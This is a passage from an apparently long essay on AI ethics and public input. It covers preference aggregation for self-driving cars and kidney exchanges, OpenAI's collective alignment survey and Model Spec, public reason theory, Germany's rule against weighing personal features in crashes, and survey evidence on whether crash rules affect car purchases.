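The five voters could still disagree despite the proof, and their disagreement would disappear when the software combined their models by averaging the weights. Suppose that in a choice between two outcomes, three voters' models favour the first by one point and two voters' models favour the second by two points. The first outcome wins a vote by three to two, but the average score favours the second by 0.2 points. Averaging gives more influence to people whose answers were more one-sided. Some people would welcome that and others would insist on one person, one vote, but this system uses averaging because it saves time.

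Such conflicts seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. But this test only compares models with each other, and nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen in those dilemmas.

The list of features matters even more than the voting rule. The software could learn to favour executives over homeless people only because its designers had included both as character types. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that using gender and profession is contentious, and that the list omits the probability and degree of harm. They also expect much of the noise from poorly informed voters to cancel out, but mistakes that most voters share will not.

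Some of the same researchers applied the method to food donations in Pittsburgh, where the charity 412 Food Rescue decides which of several hundred organizations receives each delivery. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted about 90% of their choices. This is a better use of the method, because the voters knew the work and would see the results.

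### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, gave public judgments a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with each other, and an algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several combinations tie, and a standard algorithm picks one arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues used public judgments only to choose among the tied combinations.

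The researchers first asked 100 people to name four attributes of patients that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The attributes people most often wanted considered were age, habits that affect health, and general health, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between fictional patients, who were 30 or 70, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each person judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible profiles. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission won 6.4%.

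The researchers converted these choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers patient *i* to patient *j* is

P(*i* over *j*) = *p*<sub>i</sub> / (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *p*<sub>j</sub>)

The top profile's score was 1 and the next one's was 0.24, so about 81% of people would be expected to choose the first over the second. Noothigattu and colleagues objected to using such scores as a measure of benefit. If 90% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, it doesn't follow that her transplant is worth nine times as much as the other patient's. Freedman and colleagues recognized the difficulty and repeated their simulation with scores in the same order but almost equal, from 1 down to 0.993. The results barely changed, so they depended mainly on the order in which people ranked the patients.

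Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination of that size with the highest total score. It therefore always chooses two transplants over one, whoever the patients are. In simulations of five years of an exchange, this algorithm and the standard one each matched about 62% of patients, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match, in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB.

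Using the public's judgments in this way should worry a consequentialist very little, since it hardly reduces the number of transplants. But it makes a large difference to an elderly heavy drinker with type O blood, who could fairly ask why his drinking should count against him. The survey didn't show whether people gave him lower priority because they expected the transplant to fail or because they blamed him for his illness. A doctor could tell them whether the first reason was correct, but evidence about the transplant's chances would not bear on the second.

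Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say that patients, donors, surgeons and other staff should help set them, with advice from experts, but admit that the best mix of people is unclear. Medical training, for example, doesn't seem especially helpful for judging how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

### OpenAI's survey on chatbot rules

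A kidney exchange algorithm chooses from a list of possible trades, but a chatbot can answer a question in countless ways. Its developers therefore write general rules in ordinary language and train it to follow them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) combines platform-level rules with defaults that users or developers can override.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared these rules with public opinion. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and about a third of whom lived in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because the ideal response was open to dispute, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their ranking. They also rated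 criteria for a good response and could add their own.

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to one of its reasoning models and had it rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

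The 80% figure probably overstates how much people agreed with the rules. OpenAI had trained the ranking model partly on human preference data, so where the Spec was vague, the model may have ranked first whatever people generally like. Vague passages are common. One example OpenAI gives is that a model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which is compatible with many different rankings. OpenAI lists both problems among the study's limitations. The figure also depends on the prompts, since more questions about sex and politics would have produced less agreement.

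OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a researcher read the participants' answers and suggested new wording. In the other, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks the survey could not reveal.

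A summary by a consultancy, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), describes three of the outcomes:

| Subject | Decision | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | Adopted | The new wording makes clear that the existing permission covers any topic, including a particular politician or party |
| Political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | It could allow individualized political targeting on a large scale |
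| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | OpenAI already intended to allow it but wanted more research and safeguards first |

OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content is defensible. Someone who reviews a single conversation may see a harmless letter that helps a candidate address farmers and miss a million others, each written to exploit its reader's fears. Jaques made the same complaint about judging single crashes in the Moral Machine. Tailored messages also pose the most risk to the people who receive them, whereas the participants were judging how well a chatbot had served the person asking. Separately, OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit "individualized or segmented campaign messages", even if a person reviews them before they go out.

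But OpenAI designed the survey that left these dangers out. It acknowledges that participants judged each case without weighing trade-offs, such as between adults' freedom to read erotica and children's safety. It also didn't show them the final proposals. OpenAI could have explained its objection to the participants and asked them again in a second round. If most had changed their minds, their considered judgment would have supported OpenAI's position. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to explain why it was overruling people who had heard its best argument.

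### What OpenAI has done since

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published around 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 prompts, after removing unclear or irrelevant ones (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). The criteria give people's reasons, which a ranking alone does not. On the basic income question, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and disliked any hint that poor people are lazy.

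Some criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. The researchers therefore also made a shorter list for each prompt, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. They acknowledge that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

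To score a response against the full list, the researchers weighted each criterion by its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 and nobody else saw. The researchers don't claim that this is the best formula, and they released the data partly so that others could try different ones.

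Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's overall ranking better, on about three quarters of the pairs. Hitzig and colleagues recommend the scores as a diagnostic tool and warn that a higher score is not always better. They note beside their examples that the criteria express participants' views, "not OpenAI's".

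Two months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described how the company writes its rules. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI says the public can give feedback through channels including its collective alignment work, feedback forms and published criticism, and that public feedback has led to many changes.

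The same article explains a choice that bears directly on people's distrust of consequentialist machines. OpenAI wants to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They are supposed to follow a ranked set of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even in cases where some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI argues that if models decided which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of the social good, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone. Many people might welcome this choice, but the company defends it by appealing to users' autonomy, not to survey results.

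### What the input constrains

OpenAI's staff weighed participants' views but could override them, so the participants set no limits on which rules the company could adopt. A change that the company made against its own preference would be the clearest sign of a real constraint, but none of the three outcomes in the table was such a change. The company adopted wording that clarified a principle it already held, rejected the proposal it thought dangerous, and postponed the one it already favoured.

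As in Meta's forum on AI agents, the choice of questions limited the public's influence before anyone answered. OpenAI's participants could say which response about basic income they liked best, but not whether a chatbot should discuss policy with voters. Freedman and colleagues gave people somewhat more control by letting them suggest which attributes to consider. But the researchers decided that "age" would mean a choice between 30 and 70, so the answers give no direct guidance about a patient of 50.

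OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt a change to a rule the higher that rule ranks in its hierarchy. So public input has the least influence on platform-level rules, which users cannot switch off the way they can change a default tone. This makes sense for the strictest rules, which concern things like help with building a bomb, because a survey would be a poor way to decide whether to relax them. But strict rules also cover how a chatbot may be used to influence elections, and citizens have as strong a claim to be heard on that question as a company's staff.

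The survey should not simply have bound OpenAI. Nobody elected the 1,000 participants, and people who read no English could not be chosen. Binding the company to the majority's view would have given the participants power over hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI says the work is partly meant to make its decisions more legitimate, but concedes that a process with so many automated parts may not achieve this. Surveys can't give OpenAI the right to set these rules, even though they might persuade people that it has that right.

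Public consultations can still make OpenAI easier to hold to account. The company released the data and gave reasons for rejecting proposals, so critics can check whether it ignored a widely shared objection. It could go further with little effort by stating in advance which rules are open to change and letting an outside body choose the prompts. Participants could then check whether the final wording matches what they meant.

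## Public reason: decisions that can be justified to everyone affected

OpenAI gave reasons when it rejected the proposal to allow political messages tailored to particular audiences, but public reason also requires that the people affected could accept those reasons. Reuben Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, imagines a bank that uses a computer to refuse a loan and cites divine providence. The bank's directors may sincerely believe this, but an applicant who doesn't share their faith has not received a reason she could accept.

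*Public reason* is the requirement that shared rules be justified by reasons that all reasonable people subject to them could accept. Its defenders think that imposing a rule without such reasons wrongs the people who live under it, even if the rule is a good one.

### Shared reasons and converging reasons

John Rawls gave the idea its best-known modern form. He started from the fact that careful, well-meaning people still disagree about religion and morality, because the evidence is hard to weigh and they have had different experiences. Even someone who had discovered the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else. If she used the state to enforce it, she would be ruling others by a doctrine they could reasonably reject. Binns repeats David Estlund's example that even if the Pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that the state may coerce atheists on Catholic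 grounds.

Rawls concluded that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose basic terms free and equal citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. On fundamental questions, such as who has which rights, officials should be able to defend their decisions with political values like equal liberty and fair opportunity, and with facts that are not seriously in dispute. Nobody has to give up their religion, because Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which a Catholic and a Kantian support the same principles, each for their own deeper reasons.

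His successors disagree about whether people must share the same reasons for a particular rule. Jonathan Quong thinks they must, and his definition, which Binns quotes, requires laws to be "justifiable to each of us by reference to some common point of view". Gerald Gaus thought each person needs only a sufficient reason of her own.

Suppose a government wants to prohibit care robots from lying to patients. One patient supports the ban because God forbids lying, another because lies insult her autonomy, and a third because patients will stop trusting robots that lie. Gaus would accept these different reasons as a justification for the ban. Quong would look for a reason the patients share as citizens, for example that nobody can consent to treatment on the basis of false information. Quong also thinks justification has to be sincere, so an atheist official could not justify the ban to the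 first patient by telling her that God forbids lying.

The difference between Quong's and Gaus's views matters more when somebody objects. A program might withdraw intensive care from patients with less than a 1% chance of recovery so that other patients can use the beds, and one patient's religion might forbid ending treatment. Quong holds that her religious belief doesn't count against the rule, just as it couldn't count in favour of one. Gaus holds that it can defeat the rule if it gives her sufficient reason to prefer having no such rule.

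Gaus's version protects dissenters better, but it works poorly for allocating scarce goods. If one patient's objection removes the rule, the beds will go to whoever arrived first, which is also a rule that other patients could reject. His version works better for prohibitions like the one on robots that lie, where having no rule is a real option.

### Why a survey can't settle it

Under public reason, a rule needs a justification for each person who objects to it, so a rule can fail this test even when a survey shows that most people favour it. Savulescu and colleagues point out that the Moral Machine never asked visitors whether a car should save members of their own ethnic group first. Some people did discriminate by race in smaller studies, but Savulescu and colleagues think policymakers should ignore such a preference however strong it is. Public reason explains why, since the majority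 could not offer the minority a justification that the majority itself would accept if the positions were reversed.

An unpopular rule can also be justifiable to everyone affected. Binns describes landlords who favour tenants of one religion, and a rental agency that removes this bias from the data before training a program to score applicants. Suppose 80% of the town's tenants belong to the favoured religion. Most of them might dislike the new program because they now face more competition for each flat. But they have lost only an advantage that they could never have justified to the other 20%.

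People's acceptance of a rule can also be misleading. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little reason to hope learn to want less. If disabled patients have always waited longest for treatment, a survey may find that they don't mind, but their answers are not evidence that the waiting list is fair to them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes more generally that preferences are relevant evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard. Designers also need some procedure for distinguishing legitimate disagreement from preventable harm.

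Surveys are still useful because they can turn up objections the designers hadn't thought of. Voting matters too, since several rules will often be justifiable to everyone affected. A kidney program that gives children moderate priority and one that gives them slightly more may both be justifiable, and somebody has to choose between them. Gabriel adds that a democratic process can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, which goes beyond showing that it is justified. He thinks this endorsement can make the principle binding in a way it otherwise would not be.

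### What an organization owes the people it decides about

Binns calls an organization accountable to someone if it owes that person a justification for what it does and may face a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan can ask the bank why, then accept or reject its explanation. But it is unclear whose standards should decide whether the explanation is good enough. If the bank applies its own, it can approve any explanation it gives, but if the applicant applies hers, she can reject even the most accurate and careful system, perhaps because she distrusts all statistics. Binns proposes holding both of them to standards that all reasonable people could accept.

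These standards apply to factual assumptions as well as moral ones. Binns mentions lenders that look at how fast people scroll through a website and whether they use capital letters correctly, because these habits correlate with repaying loans. An applicant might accept the correlation and still deny that it is a fair reason to refuse her. Binns tentatively suggests that a causal link may be a more legitimate ground than a mere correlation. Refusing an applicant because of her past defaults also seems easier to justify to her than refusing her because of her scrolling, since defaults concern how she has treated lenders.

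Gabriel has since applied a similar idea to AI systems in general. Developers often say that a system should follow its users' intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that these aims give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and neglect the need to justify its conduct to the people it affects. For example, a chatbot that drafts a harsh but lawful eviction letter helps the landlord, but that doesn't justify the letter to the tenant. They think a system should follow principles that come from a fair process.

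A system will also meet cases that no process has covered. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss whether it could then use shortcuts to approximate what the people affected would agree to, and suggest that it should do so by deliberating impartially. This might produce good decisions, but a machine's estimate that a tenant would have agreed doesn't justify the decision to her, any more than a landlord's estimate would. Somebody still has to give her the reasons and let her dispute them.

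### When private power counts

Rawls was mainly concerned with the state, but according to Binns, Gaus treats public reason as a limit on decision-making power in general. Binns thinks elected governments may rightly face stricter standards than companies, though companies often have to justify themselves too. Binns also thinks some choices are exempt from public reason. For example, people generally accept that dating sites sort users by gender.

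A company could reply that it obeys the law, and that a democratic legislature has already justified the law to everybody. Binns answers that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and that a breach of the law may stay hidden until the company has to explain itself. This is a good argument for making companies explain their systems, but it doesn't show that a company needs public reasons for choices that the law leaves to it. Most citizens also value the freedom to make some choices for their own reasons.

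Whether a private system needs a public justification should depend on how easily people can avoid it and how much they lose if they can't. Suppose a town has 20 employers, each with its own way of choosing staff. If one rejects an applicant for a silly reason, she has 19 other chances. But if all 20 buy the same hiring program, a single quirk in it can shut her out of every job in town, although no employer has more power than before. The program's developer now has power over her that she can't escape, and owes her reasons she could accept.

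By this standard, a carmaker's crash rule needs a public justification because a pedestrian can't avoid the cars and may be killed. A chatbot's jokes don't need one, but its rules on political messages do. Although users can switch to another chatbot, the rules also affect the voters who receive the messages, and they can't opt out.

### What an opaque model would have to supply

Developers often can't explain how a model trained on large amounts of data reaches a particular output. If a hospital can tell a patient only that a neural network ranked her ninth for a kidney, Binns suggests we may treat the justification as having failed by default.

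Opacity is less of a problem when nobody disputes the goal. Engineers can't say exactly how a car's network recognizes a cyclist, but the manufacturer can say that the network is supposed to detect everyone on the road. It can also publish how often the network misses cyclists, wheelchair users and people in dark clothes. Anyone can understand that evidence and object if the network misses one group more often. Binns similarly remarks that whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results may matter more than exactly how it finds them.

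The owner of an opaque system would therefore have to state its goal, the limits on how it may pursue that goal, the information it uses, and how often it makes mistakes about different groups of people. Decisions about individuals also require reasons specific enough to challenge. A patient who knows why she was ranked as she was could show, for instance, that the hospital recorded her age wrongly. Binns considers techniques that estimate which inputs most affected a particular output promising. But if the estimate is wrong, and the hospital cites her blood pressure when the model relied on her postcode, it will have given her a false justification. Where the stakes are this high, a simpler model that staff can read directly may be worth some loss of accuracy.

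### The German ban on weighing personal features

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) proposed 20 rules, one of which bans considering personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution in unavoidable crashes.

Parliament turned a version of this into law in July 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) applies to cars that drive themselves within approved areas. Their accident-avoidance system must aim to avoid and reduce harm and must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal features. The section omits the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another, and its rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't. It also has no rule about the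 number of people at risk, though the duty to reduce harm suggests that fewer deaths are better.

The obvious reason for the ban is that people have equal standing, which citizens with very different moral views can accept, and for gender that reason seems to be enough. Suppose a car would have spared a woman and killed a man, but it kills her because the ban stops it from considering gender. The ban has denied her an advantage that she could not have justified to him. If she argued that saving women saves more years of life because they live longer on average, the same argument would also support favouring the rich in any country where they outlive the poor.

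Age is a harder case. Suppose a car must hit either a seven-year-old with 75 years left to live or an 80-year-old with nine. The child has much more to lose, and her parents can say so without appealing to any controversial doctrine. They can add that everyone starts out young, so a rule favouring the young, unlike one favouring men, doesn't put one group below another for life.

The 80-year-old also has a reasonable objection. Under a rule that favours the young, every car on the street would be programmed to hit her before almost anyone else. Today's old people would also face this added risk without having been protected by the rule when they were children, since there were no such cars then. Neither objection seems clearly stronger, so public reason probably permits the ban on considering age but doesn't require it. Parliament's vote should carry weight on this kind of question, even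 though visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to spare the young.

A weighted lottery is a possible compromise. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk abstract from the AI & Humanity Lab, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength, and its subtitle recommends putting randomness into algorithmic decisions. If the strength of a claim were the number of years a person stands to lose, the car would spare the child about 89% of the time (75 out of 84), and the old woman would at least have a chance. But such a lottery still weighs lives by age, so German law rules it out.

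The commission's inclusion of physical constitution is the most doubtful part of the ban. Suppose a car must hit either a frail man, who would have an 80% chance of dying, or a fit man, who would have a 40% chance. In 100 such crashes, a car that always hits the fit man will kill about 40 people. A car that ignores frailty and hits each man half the time will kill about 60. The frail man could fairly complain that the ban exposes him to a much greater danger than anyone needed to face, in the name of equal treatment. The fit man could complain that his health makes him a target, but he is half as likely to die if hit. Parliament's wording may avoid the problem, because estimating how likely someone is to die is arguably different from weighing the value of his life.

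The commission also relied partly on a more practical reason. It admitted that cars do not yet have all the information they need to assess the effects of an accident reliably. A car that weighed ages might mistake a short adult for a child and kill the person beside them as a result. Everyone can accept this reason, but it will no longer apply if the sensors become good enough.

Anyone can inspect all these reasons, but the people who first weighed them were not a cross-section of road users. The commission's 14 members included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, philosophers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of Germany's largest automobile club. None of them is listed as representing pedestrians or cyclists. Public reason doesn't require everyone affected to be a member, but absent people may have objections that the members wouldn't think of. The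 commission asked for the guidance on programming cars to be public and for an independent body to review it.

### Who counts as reasonable?

Rawls and Quong count only the objections of reasonable people, whom they define as those who regard others as free and equal and will accept fair terms if others do too. This definition is meant to avoid two problems. A single fanatic could block any rule if every objection counted, and every rule would pass if the only objections that counted came from people who already agree with the designer. The definition excludes someone who wants cars to favour his ethnic group, but it doesn't exclude the child's parents or the 80-year-old.

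The definition is a moral one, and people it excludes can call it a liberal prejudice. Defenders of public reason should probably admit that it sides with people who regard others as equals against those who don't. In practice, a company might also call its critics unreasonable because their objections are inconvenient, much as experts treated the residents of Barendrecht as irrational for worrying about carbon dioxide storage. The company should therefore not decide which objections count.

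### Is maximizing welfare a public reason?

If any reason is acceptable to everyone, reducing deaths is, since people of every faith have an interest in staying alive. The German commission would license self-driving cars only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. But many reasonable people reject the claim that only total well-being matters, and Rawls treated it as one contested doctrine among others. A carmaker can therefore defend a car that minimizes deaths by citing the lives it saves, but not by citing utilitarianism.

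Public reason restricts utilitarianism's opponents too. A designer who won't let a car swerve, on the grounds that using a person as a means is always wrong, is relying on a doctrine that reasonable people reject. Public reason therefore supports distrust of consequentialist machines less than it first seems to.

It does support one version of that distrust. As under Hobbes's contract, people can object to a rule that shifts danger onto them, even if it lowers the total danger. Gabriel's example is a society that punishes an innocent person as a scapegoat to prevent violence. The rest of society may be better off, but the scapegoat has no reason to accept the punishment.

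### Does the principle pass its own test?

Some religious believers and some utilitarians reject public reason because they think a law is justified if it rests on the truth, whether or not other people could accept it. If their rejection counts, public reason can't be justified to everyone, which is what it requires of laws. If it doesn't count, public reason treats people as unreasonable merely because they disagree with it.

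One reply is that public reason is a standard for judging rules, not a rule that anyone enforces, so it needs to be true but need not be acceptable to everyone. Estlund similarly argues that a theory of this kind has to claim that its own basic principle is true. This seems the better answer, but it requires defenders of public reason to argue for a contested moral claim, that it wrongs people to rule them for reasons they couldn't accept. A utilitarian can deny this claim or debunk it like any other intuition, so public reason can't be a neutral way to settle disputes between consequentialists and their critics.

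### Justification across borders

Rawls worked out public reason for the citizens of one society, but people in many countries use the same AI systems. Gabriel gives three reasons why each society's own principles of justice aren't enough. Some societies accept oppressive practices, decent societies with different principles come into conflict, and it may be hard to divide a global technology along national borders.

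Gabriel looks for common ground in human rights, which have defenders in the African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, rule out some actions without determining what a designer should prioritize. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. Agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines that found five recurring principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Companies wrote more of the guidelines than any other kind of organization, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

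Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, would leave more to each country. They argue that deciding which values should guide cars is a political question, not a moral one. They think a community chooses and ranks its own ends, and its politics is good if it promotes those ends. Like Gabriel, they don't think engineers should wait for philosophers to find the true moral theory. But their standard offers little protection to a minority whose safety the community ranks last. The minority could only object, separately, that the community is acting immorally.

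Public reason can allow countries to adopt different rules, but not any rule they like. When the German government introduced its bill on driverless cars, it told the Bundestag that Europe did not yet have a sufficient legal framework for them. The current act accepts cars with European approval, but they must still meet the German conditions, including the ban on weighing lives by personal features. If France allowed cars to favour the young, a car might have to change its rule on entering Germany. That would be no more objectionable than a change of speed limit, since people in both countries could accept either rule. But a car that favoured one ethnic group would wrong the others in either country.

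## Consequentialist reasons to follow non-consequentialist opinion

A utilitarian who rejects public reason altogether can still have grounds to build a car that doesn't minimize deaths in every crash. If buyers refuse cars that would sacrifice them, she may save more lives by selling cars that wouldn't, since a car prevents no deaths if nobody buys it.

### What buyers said

The usual evidence that buyers would refuse cars designed to sacrifice their passengers comes from six surveys of Americans that Bonnefon and colleagues ran in 2015 and published in *Science* in 2016. Most respondents approved of sacrificing a passenger to save ten pedestrians, but in the second survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved when it would save one.

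In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with another person, sometimes a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car was 19 if it would sacrifice them and their relative, and 50 if it would protect them but kill 10 or 20 pedestrians.

The fourth survey showed most directly that people wanted others to own the self-sacrificing car. Its 267 respondents divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car, once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they would be with other people's cars working that way, and once for how likely they would be to buy one. A car that kills its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase.

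Respondents also did not want the government to require self-sacrifice by law. They were more willing to impose it on algorithms than on human drivers, but not very willing to impose it on either, and they said they would be much less likely to buy a self-driving car if the law required self-sacrifice. All these answers concerned cars that nobody could yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the answers reflected opinion at the beginning of a public debate and might not last.

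### The opt-out argument

In their later chapter on moral psychology, Bonnefon and colleagues turned these findings into a general argument. Even if ethicists agreed on the best rule for a machine, their work would do no good if enough people disliked the rule and refused to use the machine. The chapter calls this refusal the "Ethical Opt-Out". People can opt out of self-driving cars by not buying them, and of a kidney program by not registering as donors. Americans can opt out of sentencing software by electing judges who promise not to use it.

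This argument does not depend on the public being right or its distrust being accurate, since someone who avoids a hospital because of a mistaken fear still goes untreated.

Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year. Rule U makes a car minimize deaths, even if that means sacrificing its passengers. Rule C makes it follow common opinion about what a car owes its passengers. Cars with rule U prevent 90% of the deaths in whatever driving they take over, and cars with rule C prevent 80%. But more people are willing to buy cars with rule C.

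| | Rule U | Rule C |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deaths prevented where people use the cars | 90% | 80% |
| Share of driving the cars take over | 30% | 60% |
| Lives saved each year | 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 270 | 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 480 |

With U at 30% adoption, Rule C saves more lives than U whenever C's adoption is above 33.75% (270 ÷ 800). U would need 53.3% adoption (480 ÷ 900) to match C's 480 lives.

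The ten-point difference in safety overstates rule U's advantage, because few crashes force a car to choose between victims. Furey and Hill point out that human error causes most accidents, and conclude that even cars that made the wrong choice in every dilemma would save far more lives than delaying them would. If C prevented 89.5% of deaths instead of 80%, it would need only 30.2% adoption to beat U, so a tiny advantage in sales would justify choosing C.

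The opt-out argument supports C only while people are free to keep driving themselves. If every car drove itself, U would save 900 lives a year and C only 800.

Even then, it isn't obvious how far a regulator should go to please buyers. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), an economic model of this choice, finds that a larger safety advantage over human drivers can either raise or lower the best level of passenger protection. The safer the cars are, the more lives each additional buyer saves, which is a reason to attract buyers by protecting them. But people may also buy very safe cars without that protection.

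### Does the crash rule affect sales?

In the example, the rule doubles adoption. It is disputed whether real crash rules have any such effect, and the newer surveys give little support to the idea that buyers insist on cars that protect them.

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. The researchers asked them how likely they were to buy a driverless car that was safer than an ordinary car and cost the same. Then they asked again, supposing every such car had to follow one particular rule. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

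| Rule that all cars must follow | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Save the greater number | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Always save the occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Always save the pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

Every rule reduced people's willingness to buy the cars. But a rule that protected occupants reduced it no less than one that saved the greater number, and Japanese participants were most willing to buy cars that put pedestrians first. A consequentialist who wanted to maximize sales in Japan would therefore sometimes have to give passengers less protection than a rule that minimizes deaths would. Some of the drop may also come from the order of the questions, since participants gave their first answer before reading the possible rules.

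About 77% of British participants and 79% of Japanese participants would buy a car under at least one of the three rules. Takaguchi and colleagues therefore suggest letting buyers choose a rule at first, and perhaps requiring all cars to save the greater number once few human drivers remain. In the example above, if a choice of rules raised adoption to 70% and buyers split evenly between U and C, the cars would save 595 lives a year.

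Julian Savulescu, one of Takaguchi's co-authors, had argued against free choice a year earlier. He and his colleagues feared that people would program their cars to save people like themselves, and that everyone would be worse off as a result. A short menu with no option to discriminate prevents people from favoring their own kind, but everyone could still end up worse off, and pedestrians would still have no say in the settings of the car that hits them.

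Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about four rules for autonomous vehicles. Only 42% would buy a car that always protects its owner, and 44% would buy one that minimizes deaths. But 77% would buy a car with a hybrid rule, which protects the owner over pedestrians but saves the larger group when only pedestrians are at risk.

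This result is odd because the hybrid treats the owner exactly as the unpopular owner-protecting car does. Buyers may have liked that it also saves the greater number when it can. But everyone read about the hybrid last, after three less attractive options, so the order may explain some of its lead.

Two studies tried to compare crash rules with buyers' other concerns and reached opposite conclusions. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,006 Americans to divide 100 points among ten obstacles to adoption, based on how important each was to overcome. The choice between passenger and pedestrian received the most, 13.8 on average, ahead of bad weather (12.1) and legal liability (9.6). The lead was modest, since an even split would have given each obstacle ten points.

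In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between imaginary cars that differed in price, accident risk, who was liable for a crash, how far the algorithm was personalized, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protected had no significant effect. Cars were much more attractive when the accident risk was lower, and when manufacturers or software developers were liable instead of drivers.

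Kim's method is closer to buying a car, because participants had to give up one thing to get another. People may sincerely call the dilemma important and still choose the cheaper, safer car. But an average effect near zero could also hide opposite preferences that cancel out. Men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver, so either rule might still put some buyers off.

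Saravanos (2026, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*) found in a survey from 17 countries that people's intention to use partly automated cars depended mainly on whether they thought the cars useful and enjoyable and expected other people to approve. This is weak evidence about how crash rules affect people's willingness to use self-driving cars, because his model didn't include crash rules and the cars he studied need a human driver ready to take over.

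None of these studies observed people spending their own money on self-driving cars. On the present evidence, a crash rule probably affects sales much less than the example assumes, and the rule that would sell the most cars differs from country to country. This weakens the case for protecting passengers first, but the general argument still holds, because a rule that causes few extra deaths needs to attract only a few extra buyers to make up for them.

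### Why a consequentialist might not want a machine to calculate

Adoption is only one consequentialist reason to build a machine that follows rules. Consequentialists have long had similar reasons for teaching rules to people.

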